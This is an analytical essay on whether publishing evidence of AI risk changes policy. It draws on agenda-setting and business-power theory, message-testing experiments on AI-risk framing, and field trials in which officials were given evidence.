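# Whether publishing evidence of AI risk changes policy when powerful actors resist

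## How publishing evidence is supposed to change policy, and why it may not

Since 2023, AI researchers, campaign groups and former employees of AI companies have published many warnings about AI, including open letters, safety test results and insider accounts of how the companies work. Many of these warnings are meant to persuade governments to regulate the firms that build the most capable systems. The people who publish them expect officials and voters to support regulation once they understand the danger. The feared harms range from fraud and lost jobs to catastrophes in which AI helps someone build a biological weapon or people lose control of the systems. Experts disagree about how likely the worst of these harms are, so an official may read the evidence carefully and still reasonably reject a proposal.

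The campaigners' expectation rests on the awareness theory of change, the view that policy fails mainly because people do not know of a danger, so informing them will change policy. (Charities and their funders use "theory of change" to mean an account of how an activity leads to a result.) Political scientists were arguing about versions of this view long before anyone applied it to AI. Some study how information comes to influence decisions when officials have so little time. Others think ignorance is rarely the obstacle, and study who would lose from a change.

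### From publication to enforcement

In theory, published evidence changes policy in five steps. People believe the evidence. The issue then gains salience, meaning that people give it more weight relative to other issues, whatever their opinion on it. Officials feel pressure from voters, or the evidence persuades them directly. They make a decision, and an agency carries it out. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so if each succeeded 70% of the time, the whole chain would succeed about one time in six. The 70% figure is invented, but it illustrates how a campaign can do fairly well at every step and still not produce a law. Private briefings for officials, the core of the campaign group ControlAI's plan, skip the public steps, so fewer steps can fail.

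Readers may distrust whoever publishes the evidence, or they may believe the evidence but care more about rent. In June 2025, 47% of Americans told the pollster YouGov that AI would harm society, up from 34% the previous December, yet only about 1% named AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. Officials who do feel pressure may have no workable measure to propose. If they have one, it may fail at a veto point, a person or body that can block it alone, such as a governor, a president or a legislative chamber. Even a law that passes can go unenforced because nobody funds the inspectors.

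The early part of the chain relies on what scholars of science communication call the information deficit model, which holds that people who disagree with experts lack facts and that supplying the facts will close the gap. Critics reply that people also judge a warning by who delivers it and by what they already value. Something similar holds for officials. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) separates two difficulties they face, uncertainty and ambiguity. Uncertainty is a lack of information, and officials deal with it largely by deciding whom to trust. Ambiguity means the same problem can be understood in several ways, and more data will not remove it. Tobacco has been seen as a source of jobs and tax revenue, a legal pleasure that harms its users, and an epidemic, and each view points to a different policy. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney,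 2017) therefore advises that people who want policy to follow evidence have to frame the problem, which means choosing the aspect of it that their message puts first.

There is some evidence that the way people frame AI affects whether public attention to it influences policymakers. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of research on how issues become policy, describes a 2024 study by Schiff that compared public attention to AI on social media with attention in Congress. Public attention led congressional attention only where people were discussing AI's economic side. Discussion of its ethics had no such effect, even though members of Congress were themselves becoming more interested in ethics. The study measured what Congress paid attention to, not what it enacted, and talk of extinction may have a different effect from talk of ethics. Still, the result gives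 some reason to doubt that all public concern reaches officials equally.

### Windows, and long periods of nothing

Agenda-setting means getting an issue onto the list of things officials are actively considering. The best-known account of it is in John Kingdon's 1984 book on the US federal government, which describes three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work up proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, interest groups and the national mood. Major policy changes happen when the three streams meet during a short "window of opportunity", but Cairney and Zahariadis stress that most windows close before anyone uses them.

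On this account, evidence of danger feeds one stream out of three. The policy stream is slow because a proposal usually spends years circulating among researchers, legislative staff and interest groups, who trim it until it looks feasible, affordable and acceptable to elected officials. Attention shifts much faster, so a solution that nobody has prepared in advance tends to be ready too late. Kingdon also noticed that officials may give a problem sustained attention only once they know that a solution exists, which is awkward for people who publish warnings and leave the remedy for later.

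Thomas Birkland, whose work Signé reviews, found that disasters and other dramatic events do not automatically open a window for policy change. Whether they do depends on whether the public was already somewhat interested in the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Later scholars distinguish an agenda window, in which an issue gains a place on the agenda and perhaps a promise of action, from a decision window, in which parties and veto holders bargain over whether anything becomes law. Different people matter in each, and those who are good at winning a promise may not be able to get a law passed.

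Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why most policies hardly move for years and then change abruptly. They argue that governments, like people, can attend closely to only a few things at a time, so they leave nearly everything else to small communities of specialists (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006, in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*). An interest that dominates such a community holds a "policy monopoly", supported by a favourable public image of the subject. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had one for as long as the public associated it with progress and technical expertise. When opponents linked it to danger and environmental damage, outsiders felt entitled to intervene and the monopoly began to collapse. Each new participant then drew in others, so the change reinforced itself.

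Baumgartner and colleagues use US crime policy as an example of sudden change. In the late 1960s, as crime rose and riots broke out in major cities, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all increased together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. This is about as good a case as the awareness theory could have, but Baumgartner and colleagues decline to name coverage, opinion or hearings as the primary cause, because each was driving the others. Anyone who credits a law to a particular letter or report has the same problem, usually with much less data.

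They also compared Gallup's record of what Americans called the most important problem with what national institutions produced, ordering those outputs by "institutional friction", roughly how hard the rules make it to act. The match with public priorities was weaker where friction was higher. A hearing needs a willing committee chair, while a statute needs two chambers and a president. So a campaign that raises public concern will probably produce many hearings and few laws, even if nobody tries to resist it.

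### Power as the obstacle

People often do set out to resist, and the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why this is easier for some than for others. According to the economics reference site Econlib, he argued that large groups suffer from free riding, because people who would gain from a joint effort get the benefit whether or not they contribute. Olson's name is often linked to the slogan "concentrated benefits and dispersed costs", but the blog post *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* points out that his main concern was how groups get members to pay in the first place. One answer was that lobbying is a by-product of an association selling its members something they want anyway and spending the surplus on politics.

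A concentrated interest, a small group with much to gain or lose from a decision, has less of this difficulty. When a handful of AI companies face a costly rule, each can justify hiring lobbyists on its own, while most of the millions of people the rule would make slightly safer cannot justify spending an afternoon on it. Olson's argument is a problem for the awareness theory because all of those people could be fully informed and still sensibly leave the work to someone else. The argument somewhat overstates the difficulty, since people join campaigns for reasons other than gain and rich donors fund some of them, but it is a good guide to which side will usually have more staff.

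Olson's groups fight in the open, but Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, two American political scientists, thought that the most effective use of power prevents open conflict. *Two Faces of Power* (1962) describes how a person can use power to sustain values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of public view. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) calls this "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues. Bachrach and Baratz were criticizing Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, which had found that power there was widely spread. Dahl had observed that a citizens' commission never vetoed the mayor's proposals and concluded that it had virtually no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have had so much power that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike.

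A commission with no power would leave the same record as one with total power. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the idea of nondecisions lumps together issues that someone covertly suppressed and issues that the general bias of a system kept down, and that it gives researchers little to work with. The objection seems right as a warning. When no AI bill appears, the cause could be an industry's influence or a lack of interest, and choosing between them requires some evidence that a person actually blocked something.

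Steven Lukes, a political theorist, went further in *Power: A Radical View*, arguing that power can also shape what people want, so that they never form a grievance that someone would have to suppress. People who have come to see a technology's course as inevitable will not ask for limits on it, however many reports they read. Lukes recognized that when people seem content, it is difficult for an observer to tell whether their consent was manufactured. His idea is a good reason to interpret opinion polls cautiously, but it is poorly suited to explaining any single vote.

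The most easily tested account comes from Pepper Culpepper, who studied the rules on hostile takeovers (purchases of a company against its managers' wishes). These rules matter enormously to managers, but voters rarely notice them. Culpepper calls policymaking on such subjects quiet politics, and found that organised managers usually get the rules they want. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a discussion of his book, their main tools are lobbying capacity and the deference that legislators and reporters show to their expertise, both of which Culpepper rated above campaign donations. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) adds that governments need that expertise to understand complicated technical situations. AI seems an extreme case, because much of what anyone knows about the newest models comes from the companies that build them.

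Culpepper (2012) sums up the finding in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". An American Affairs article cites a study that similarly found the US Chamber of Commerce tended to lose when it lacked public support. The salience theory is the only theory of power in which publicity plays a large part, and it partly supports the awareness theory. But business loses power when voters care about an issue more than about other things, and they can know a great deal about it without caring that much. Companies can also try to keep an issue technical and dull, or raise the salience of a rival concern such as jobs or foreign competition. Researchers whom Signé cites describe the largest technology firms as active in all three of Kingdon's streams at once, promoting some problems over others, offering their own products as solutions and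 paying for lobbying and research.

### The argument among AI campaigners

People who work on AI safety have argued about this among themselves. A 2026 forum post, *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, states the awareness theory plainly. Its author runs a think tank that briefs policymakers and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. Good safety practices already exist, the author writes, but companies and governments do not apply them "because awareness is low". The author estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and thinks this is the main reason they are not worried. The proposed remedy is more advocacy and a lot of repetition, in a field that has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in the United States.

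The estimate is one practitioner's impression. The post also reports that, of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance, exactly one contained the word "takeover" and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned risks to human survival. A reader who searched the same submissions by meaning found 108, about 7%, that raised loss of control or something close to it. The author replied that loss of control and extinction are different claims, which is fair, though an official who read those 108 would have come across the basic worry. The post adds that industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did. The author takes this as a sign that campaigners invest too little, though Olson would have predicted the gap.

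The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strict AI legislation until its money ran out in 2025, agreed that the field needed more advocates but differed on the obstacles they faced. Its staff argued that a useful safety technique tends to spread unaided because engineers want their systems to work, whereas a law creates losers who will do what they can to stop it. They put the value of the field's policy work at roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. With P near zero, improving Q achieves almost nothing. They thought that showing a measure is good for society is not enough, because legislators also want to know who else supports it and whether it can pass.

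Yet the same lobbyists gave one of the best arguments for taking ignorance seriously. If a congressional aide works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics, and each topic has 25 live proposals, the aide has one hour a year for each proposal, before interruptions. Such an aide can be ignorant of a danger that newspapers have covered for years. The group held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years and got its edits into three draft bills. A former staff member of the group wrote that they did not really know what its overall impact was.

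### Why an official might do nothing

Officials may fail to act on evidence of AI risk for three reasons that look alike from outside. They may not know of the danger. They may know the evidence but disagree about the danger or the proposed remedy. Or they may accept both and still have reasons not to act, such as pressure from a donor or party leader, concern for a factory in the district, fear of losing ground to China, or a bill that has no chance of passing.

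Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, is a good example of informed disagreement. Ball takes superintelligence (AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental work) fairly seriously, but opposes most early regulation, arguing that a clumsy government would lock in bad rules. Telling Ball about the risk again would change nothing. After an international AI summit in Delhi, Ball reported that many officials abroad had heard and dismissed the talk of very powerful AI, in part because they took it for an American imperial project. The 2026 post replies that such distrust calls for messengers independent of American companies. That may be right, but it concedes that there was an obstacle other than ignorance.

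A governor who vetoes a bill that AI companies oppose may have feared the companies or may have agreed with them. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate the difference with a sentry who levels a gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt. If the man halts because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has exercised no power. The governor's stated reasons are limited evidence, because a governor who was afraid would be unlikely to admit it. Better evidence includes what the governor did before the companies spoke up, what happened to colleagues who defied them, and whether the governor later backed a version of the bill that met the stated objection.

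"Policy changed" and "officials ignored the warning" are both vague phrases. Signé distinguishes between setting the agenda, adopting a policy and implementing it, and notes that many issues stall between these stages. Dividing the outcomes a little more finely is useful for AI, because so much has depended on companies' promises.

| Step | What counts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials hold hearings, ask questions or give speeches about the danger | They move on to another subject |
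| Stated position | An official or public body goes on record for or against a course of action | Nobody has to do anything |
| Voluntary commitment | A company makes a public promise that no authority can enforce as law | The company drops or reinterprets it |
| Binding rule | A public authority gains a requirement it can back with penalties or orders | The authority lacks staff, evidence or will |
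| Enforcement | The authority uses the rule on an actual company | The penalty is too small to matter |

The steps rank outcomes by how binding they are, not how wise the policy is, so a foolish law ranks above a sensible promise. Governments can skip steps by passing a binding rule where no company had promised anything, or move back down when a new administration repeals what the last one did.

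## Experiments on how warnings about AI affect the public

Researchers can most easily run experiments on the early steps from publication to policy, in which people believe a warning and start to care about it. In a randomised trial, they assign people to groups at random, show each group a different message and compare the answers. Since the groups are otherwise alike, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the messages. Several teams have run such trials or message tests on AI. Warnings changed what people thought, but people found one harm most threatening and a different one made them most willing to act.

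### Whether people take in the warnings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract the public from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the larger worry throughout.

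Hoes had referred to extinction fears on social media as "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which takes those fears seriously, described the phrase as obnoxious but accepted the result, reasoning that any bias of hers would have favored the opposite finding. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. That qualification matters because a congressional committee has limited time for hearings, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects there even if survey respondents can easily worry about both.

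The economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI's environmental impact in a trial of 2,142 people, divided among four treatment groups and a control group. Negative messages raised support for regulation. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference, which is mild evidence against the view that people judge a warning mainly by its source. However, a scientist and a journalist are more alike as messengers than an AI company and a protest group are.

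Catastrophic risks can also be made concrete enough to grip people. The forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study in which participants read several stories about AI risks, all but one taken from real news reports. The most compelling was the invented one, about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. However, that story concerned one person and a chemical weapon, and a writer would find it harder to make the end of humanity as compelling.

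### Which warnings make people want to act

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial with 3,467 British adults. It tested 11 arguments about AI, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction, and measured how willing people were to act. The lab's director summarised the results in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). Environmental damage scored highest and extinction lowest. On an index that set environmental damage at 100, jobs scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Willingness to act correlated more strongly with anger than with fear or anxiety, but this may be because people already inclined to protest anger more easily.

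The lab had also asked what makes people see AI as a threat, and autonomous weapons came first, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The harm that most alarmed people was therefore not the one that most moved them to act. The article in Waging Nonviolence suggests a reason. A data centre needs a planning application, a water permit and approval from elected officials, so its opponents know where to go and what to ask for, while people who fear autonomous weapons have no equivalent meeting to attend. When Gallup asked Americans about construction in their own area, 71% opposed an AI data centre and 53% opposed a nuclear power plant.

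In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe). Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk did better among 18-to-24-year-olds, but still ranked fourth.

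This technique, maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, which avoids the usual problem of respondents rating everything highly, but it only ranks messages against each other. The experiment had no control group that saw no message, so the winning messages may have had no effect on anyone, and the losing ones might have affected people who saw them alone. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme well. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that respondents picked the other two as best about as often as they picked them as worst. A different set of extinction messages might have done better too.

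The two rankings agree about extinction but not about jobs. The difference may come from the countries or the wording, but focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe offer a better explanation. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs, yet tended to think retraining was their own responsibility and rarely connected job loss with politics. A message about jobs could therefore rank as the most compelling but do much less well when researchers measure willingness to act. The rankings are also incomplete, since Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental harms.

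Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings about extinction do badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms for AI, and some other findings fit these explanations badly. The catastrophe headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments raised concern, which they should not have done if thoughts of death made people dismiss a warning. *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M.'s study of 16 AI worries, found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about effects on society, while only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society.

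A simpler explanation is that extinction warnings often leave people with nobody to blame and nothing to do. *UK Compass*, a 2026 report that combined a survey of 2,774 British adults with a test of five policy messages, found that the best messages named an actor, a consequence and a remedy. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to explain social issues, gave similar advice after research with 8,255 people (*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). Its guide, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), advises communicators to emphasise the people who design and operate AI, so that the public sees it as something people can influence. An extinction warning could follow this advice by naming the companies and proposing a particular law. A fair test of the extinction frame would compare such a warning with an equally specific message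 about AI's effect on water or jobs.

### What a message test can establish

A randomised trial is good evidence that one message changed its readers' views more than another did under the conditions of the trial. Those conditions favour the message because participants have agreed to read it and hear no opposing arguments. In ordinary life, most people would scroll past it. Opponents of a real campaign for AI rules will also soon argue that the rules will destroy jobs or let China take the lead, and a message that is persuasive on its own may be much less so once people hear those arguments.

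People are also poor at predicting which messages will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a field test of climate advertisements on 350,000 people. People said beforehand that gentle and polite messages would motivate them, but the advertisements that drew the strongest response told people what to do and showed images of climate damage. This is a serious problem for the American ranking of 18 messages, which relies entirely on people's own judgement of what is compelling.

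Social Change Lab's experiment was better at measuring action because it included a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of participants had signed by the end. But signing takes only a few seconds and predicts little about who will later attend a meeting. The sample is also too small to rank the harms precisely. Splitting 3,467 people evenly among 11 arguments gives about 315 readers each. If about a quarter of each group signed, a gap of up to seven percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The top and bottom of such a ranking are more trustworthy than the order in the middle.

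Another weakness is that researchers usually measure responses only minutes after people read the message. Some of the messages in *UK Compass* scored well at first but much worse once people had reflected on them. In an experiment on another topic, conversations with a chatbot raised support for transgender rights, but the gains had shrunk after a week. A bill can take a year or more to pass, so a campaign needs to know how many people will still care by then, and none of the AI results described here shows that.

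Many of the researchers are campaigners, or close to them. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, a Manifund funding proposal for an earlier version of its study, Social Change Lab listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its donors and noted that its founder had worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Such a group has reason to welcome a finding that environmental harms mobilise people best. The trial used random assignment and a plan registered in advance, which limit how much the researchers' sympathies can affect the analysis. But researchers still write the messages, so one about water could do better than one about superintelligence just because it is livelier. The lab also warned in the proposal that messages which work in a controlled setting may fail outside it. Any bias among Trippenbach and colleagues would run the other way,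 since they say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They still reported that such warnings work badly on nearly everyone else.

Average effects may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a protest movement needs only a small number of people willing to give it their free time. A message that had no effect on 98% of readers but strongly moved the other 2% would come last in most of these tests. The record of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, is mixed. Its London march with another group in February 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak, which is tiny by London standards but far more than the few dozen who turned out the previous summer. Later that year, its volunteer sign-ups rose from about 100 a week to 681 in the week when a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a warning about extinction, according to Formosa Deportiva's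 press report *Pull the plug*.

### Agreement and salience

Polls show that public opinion of AI leans negative in the US and Britain. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest study finds* reports that 24% of the British public think AI is positive for humanity, 39% disagree, and 57% expect it to cause widespread unemployment.

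People also lean towards caution when choosing between policies. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and India. They showed respondents pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they favoured safety or innovation, public or private control, and national or international rules. Respondents chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times the gap on either of the other two choices. Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences. Respondents with high incomes, high levels of education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly, which may matter because officials and their advisers tend to come from that group.

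These results don't show how much people care. Trippenbach and colleagues used June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. People can widely agree about an issue without making it a priority, and elections depend mostly on the issues that voters rank highest.

An invented district with 100,000 voters illustrates the difference. Suppose its opinions match the AP-NORC poll, so that 64,000 voters think AI is developing too fast and 8,000 think it is too slow. Suppose also that 1% of voters decide mainly on AI, roughly the share who named it as the country's top problem in Gallup's 2025 poll. That is 1,000 people. If they divide eight to one, as the wider public does, about 890 want AI slowed and 110 want the opposite. Finally, suppose that half of each side would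 have voted for the candidate they agree with anyway, for other reasons. The net number of votes that a candidate wins by promising to regulate AI is then:

voters × share who decide on the issue × (share for − share against) × share who can change their vote

or 100,000 × 0.01 × (0.89 − 0.11) × 0.5, which is 390.

The same formula gives 100,000 × 0.20 × 0.04 × 0.5, or 400, for an issue that divides the public 52 to 48 but decides 20% of votes. A candidate gains slightly more from a four-point lead on that issue than from an eight-to-one lead on AI. An opponent of regulation who is 4,000 votes ahead can ignore the AI voters, because 390 people switching sides narrows the gap by only 780. If 5% of voters decided on AI, with opinion still split eight to one, about 1,950 would switch and the gap would shrink by 3,900, nearly the whole lead.

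The example leaves out a lot. Most people weigh several issues together, and a few hundred votes can decide a party primary. Voters also need candidates who differ on the subject, and for years parties in Europe and the United States hardly mentioned AI or automation in their platforms. But the arithmetic explains why officials can read a poll showing a large majority for regulation and do nothing, and why the sharp rise in AI's salience in September 2026 mattered more to campaigners than another few points of agreement would have.

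### Extinction or everyday harms

The experiments suggest that campaigners would win more supporters by talking about jobs, children or the local water supply. Many campaigners mainly fear something else, and they disagree about whether winning laws on those subjects would help.

Trippenbach and colleagues think public concern about AI's present harms could lead to laws that also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Their example is the reaction to teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, and rose only when those stories reached the press in August 2025. A law responding to such deaths might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also be useful against a catastrophe. They compare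 this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda. But they caution that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots or parental controls, which would calm the public without giving any regulator the power or skill to deal with more dangerous systems.

The Dutch town of Zeewolde illustrates both the strength and the limits of campaigns about everyday harms. Meta proposed a very large data centre there in 2021, and residents, farmers and climate activists objected to its electricity use and the secrecy of the negotiations. The council approved it anyway. According to Waging Nonviolence, opponents then won a majority on the council, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and the company gave up in July 2022. The Netherlands went on to restrict the largest data centres to two sites, so the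 campaigners got a binding national rule against the wishes of one of the world's richest companies. But the rule only governs location, and Meta could still build elsewhere and train whatever models it liked. Enough local refusals would make computing power scarcer and slow AI down somewhat, though that was not the residents' aim.

The argument for continuing to talk about extinction is that campaigners' demands then match what they fear. Someone who joins a campaign over water may be satisfied once the company recycles its water. Campaigners who privately care about superintelligence but publicly discuss electricity bills also risk looking dishonest when somebody notices. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that extinction warnings do not make people care less about other harms, so campaigners may lose little by mentioning both.

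Critics of the extinction frame also question who benefits from it. A commentary in Undark asked why the people who build and profit from AI were leading the call to focus on existential risk, and suggested that pointing to a hypothetical threat costs them much less than fixing present harms. The experiments do not settle this, because they measured what readers worry about, not whether companies escape responsibility for harm. The objection is weaker against campaigners who want binding limits on AI companies, since those limits would be very expensive for the companies.

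Present evidence suggests that messages about everyday harms draw more people to a town hall meeting than messages about extinction, but it gives much less reason to drop extinction altogether. The claim that most needs testing is that concern about everyday harms spills over into support for safety tests for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Researchers could recruit people with a message about jobs, children or water, then ask them some weeks later to write to a legislator in support of these tests. If they wrote more often than people who had seen no message, the indirect route would look promising. If they didn't, campaigners would know that they had built support for other causes but not for frontier AI safety.

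## What happens when officials are given evidence

Officials decide whether to act on public concern, and some campaigners take evidence directly to them. Social scientists have tested this approach by choosing at random which officials to inform and recording what they did. Most trials concerned tax letters, veterans' benefits or state budgets, and only a few touched on AI. The trials show that officials sometimes change policy when they learn something new, but the clearest successes involved small changes that nobody had organised to stop. Evidence on decisions that powerful groups fight over is less direct and gives the awareness theory less support.

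### Mayors, cities and tax letters

The best evidence for the awareness theory comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities at its 2016 convention for mayors about to start a term. They randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors there to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor presented studies showing that such letters increase payment, showed the mayors a template and gave them a short written summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Surveyors telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and found that about 32% of the control group used reminders. Attending the session had raised the chance of using them by about 10 percentage points.

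That figure describes mayors who actually attended. Keener mayors are more likely to turn up, so a simple comparison of those who came with those who stayed away would be misleading. Hjort and colleagues instead used the random invitation, which amounts to this calculation:

effect of attending = (adoption among invited − adoption among uninvited) ÷ (attendance among invited − attendance among uninvited)

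The estimated effect of attending implies that the invitation alone raised adoption by only about 4 points. The estimate for attending has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from about zero to 20 points.

In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality, and then saw the result of a real study. On average they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the result, though roughly a quarter of them did not move at all. They showed no general tendency to resist findings that contradicted them, but they paid too little attention to the quality of the evidence. Under some simplifying assumptions, the ratio of the weight an official puts on a study to the weight they put on their earlier opinion should rise in proportion to the number of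 people studied. A study from Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one from Jamaica, but the ratio was only 1.8 times as high.

Hjort and colleagues conclude that a lack of information had been holding policy back. This seems right for tax reminder letters, which they chose partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial. The letters also bring in more revenue for the mayor, and late taxpayers have no lobby to oppose them. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation from the same trusted organisers might have worked as well without any research behind it.

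American cities have made less use of evidence, even when they produced it themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to how they deal with the public. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter about unpaid traffic fines. City staff had helped design the messages and had dealt with legal and political objections beforehand. Even so, the cities kept using the new message after only 27% of the trials.

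The strength of the evidence hardly affected whether cities kept a message. They kept 30% of the messages that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had apparently made things slightly worse. Whether the city already sent a similar message mattered far more. Cities kept the new wording in 14 of the 21 trials that had altered an existing message, but in only 6 of the 52 that had created a new one. In the other 46, they stopped sending anything. Staff had not forgotten what they learned, since 14 of the 15 who said they remembered the results recalled them correctly. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages, priority from decision-makers was a leading answer, while stronger evidence and reminders came last.

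DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. Somebody has to make room for a new letter in next year's work, whereas an old letter goes out anyway, with whatever wording it contains. They estimate that the cities obtained about a third of the improvement available to them. The result counts against the awareness theory because these cities had the knowledge and faced no opponent, yet most of the findings went unused. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the session had persuaded more mayors in municipalities that already sent some kind of reminder, although they caution that another model could explain the pattern.

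### Legislators and their voters

Unlike a mayor, who can start sending letters without asking anyone, a legislator has one vote among many and will usually want to know what voters think as well as what works. Butler and Nickerson (2011, *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion, which suggests that some would otherwise have voted against it only because they did not know what it was.

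Alexander Coppock, another political scientist, reanalysed Butler and Nickerson's experiment in 2014 and concluded that legislators had passed the information on to colleagues with similar views, nearly doubling its total effect. But an error made the code for the reanalysis treat all legislators as equally close in ideology. After correcting it, Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew the claim that the information had spread. The correction does not affect Butler and Nickerson's own finding, but it removes a reason to hope that briefing a few legislators will inform the others.

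Opinion data had much less effect in a larger trial. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 state legislators to use a website that showed what their constituents thought about subjects such as abortion, immigration, gun sales and the minimum wage. Despite repeated invitations, only 11% opened it, and in a second study only 2.3% did. Those who looked were no better afterwards at estimating their constituents' opinions, but this result rests on fewer than 60 people, because only 22% of the roughly 260 legislators who opened the site in the first study answered the follow-up survey. The finding that most legislators never looked is much firmer.

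The two trials differed in several ways, any of which could explain the gap. The New Mexico legislators were about to vote on a temporary budget question that few people were following, so many of them probably had no settled view. Nearly every American legislator has already taken a position on abortion, often publicly and often with their party. New information is less useful to someone who would have to break a promise to act on it. Butler and Nickerson also supplied the figures just when legislators needed them, while Kalla and Porter asked busy people to log in to a website about bills that might never come up. A report on AI risk that reaches an official when no decision is pending will probably fare more like the website.

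### Who delivers the evidence

In the trial of environmental messages described earlier, members of the public responded about equally to a scientist and a journalist. Legislators seem to care more about who the messenger is. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, report an experiment with 81 members of the lower house in a Southern state, which was considering 16 bills to help veterans. Each bill had a drawback, such as lost tax revenue or opposition from business groups. A disabled veteran who lobbied for veterans briefed some members in person about four of the bills, chosen at random. A legislative staffer gave other members the same information in the same way.

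When members had received no briefing on a bill, they cosponsored it (publicly put their names to it) 16.3% of the time. The rate was 13.5% after a briefing from the veteran, a difference small enough to be chance, and 26.7% after a briefing from the staff member. Some of that increase came from the staff member happening to draw more popular bills, and adjusting for this reduced the increase to about 4 percentage points. The remaining increase is unlikely to be a fluke, because similar briefings in the same legislature had raised cosponsorship by about 5 points a year earlier. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes meeting about 75 legislators for such briefings on behalf of a caucus interested in the subject.

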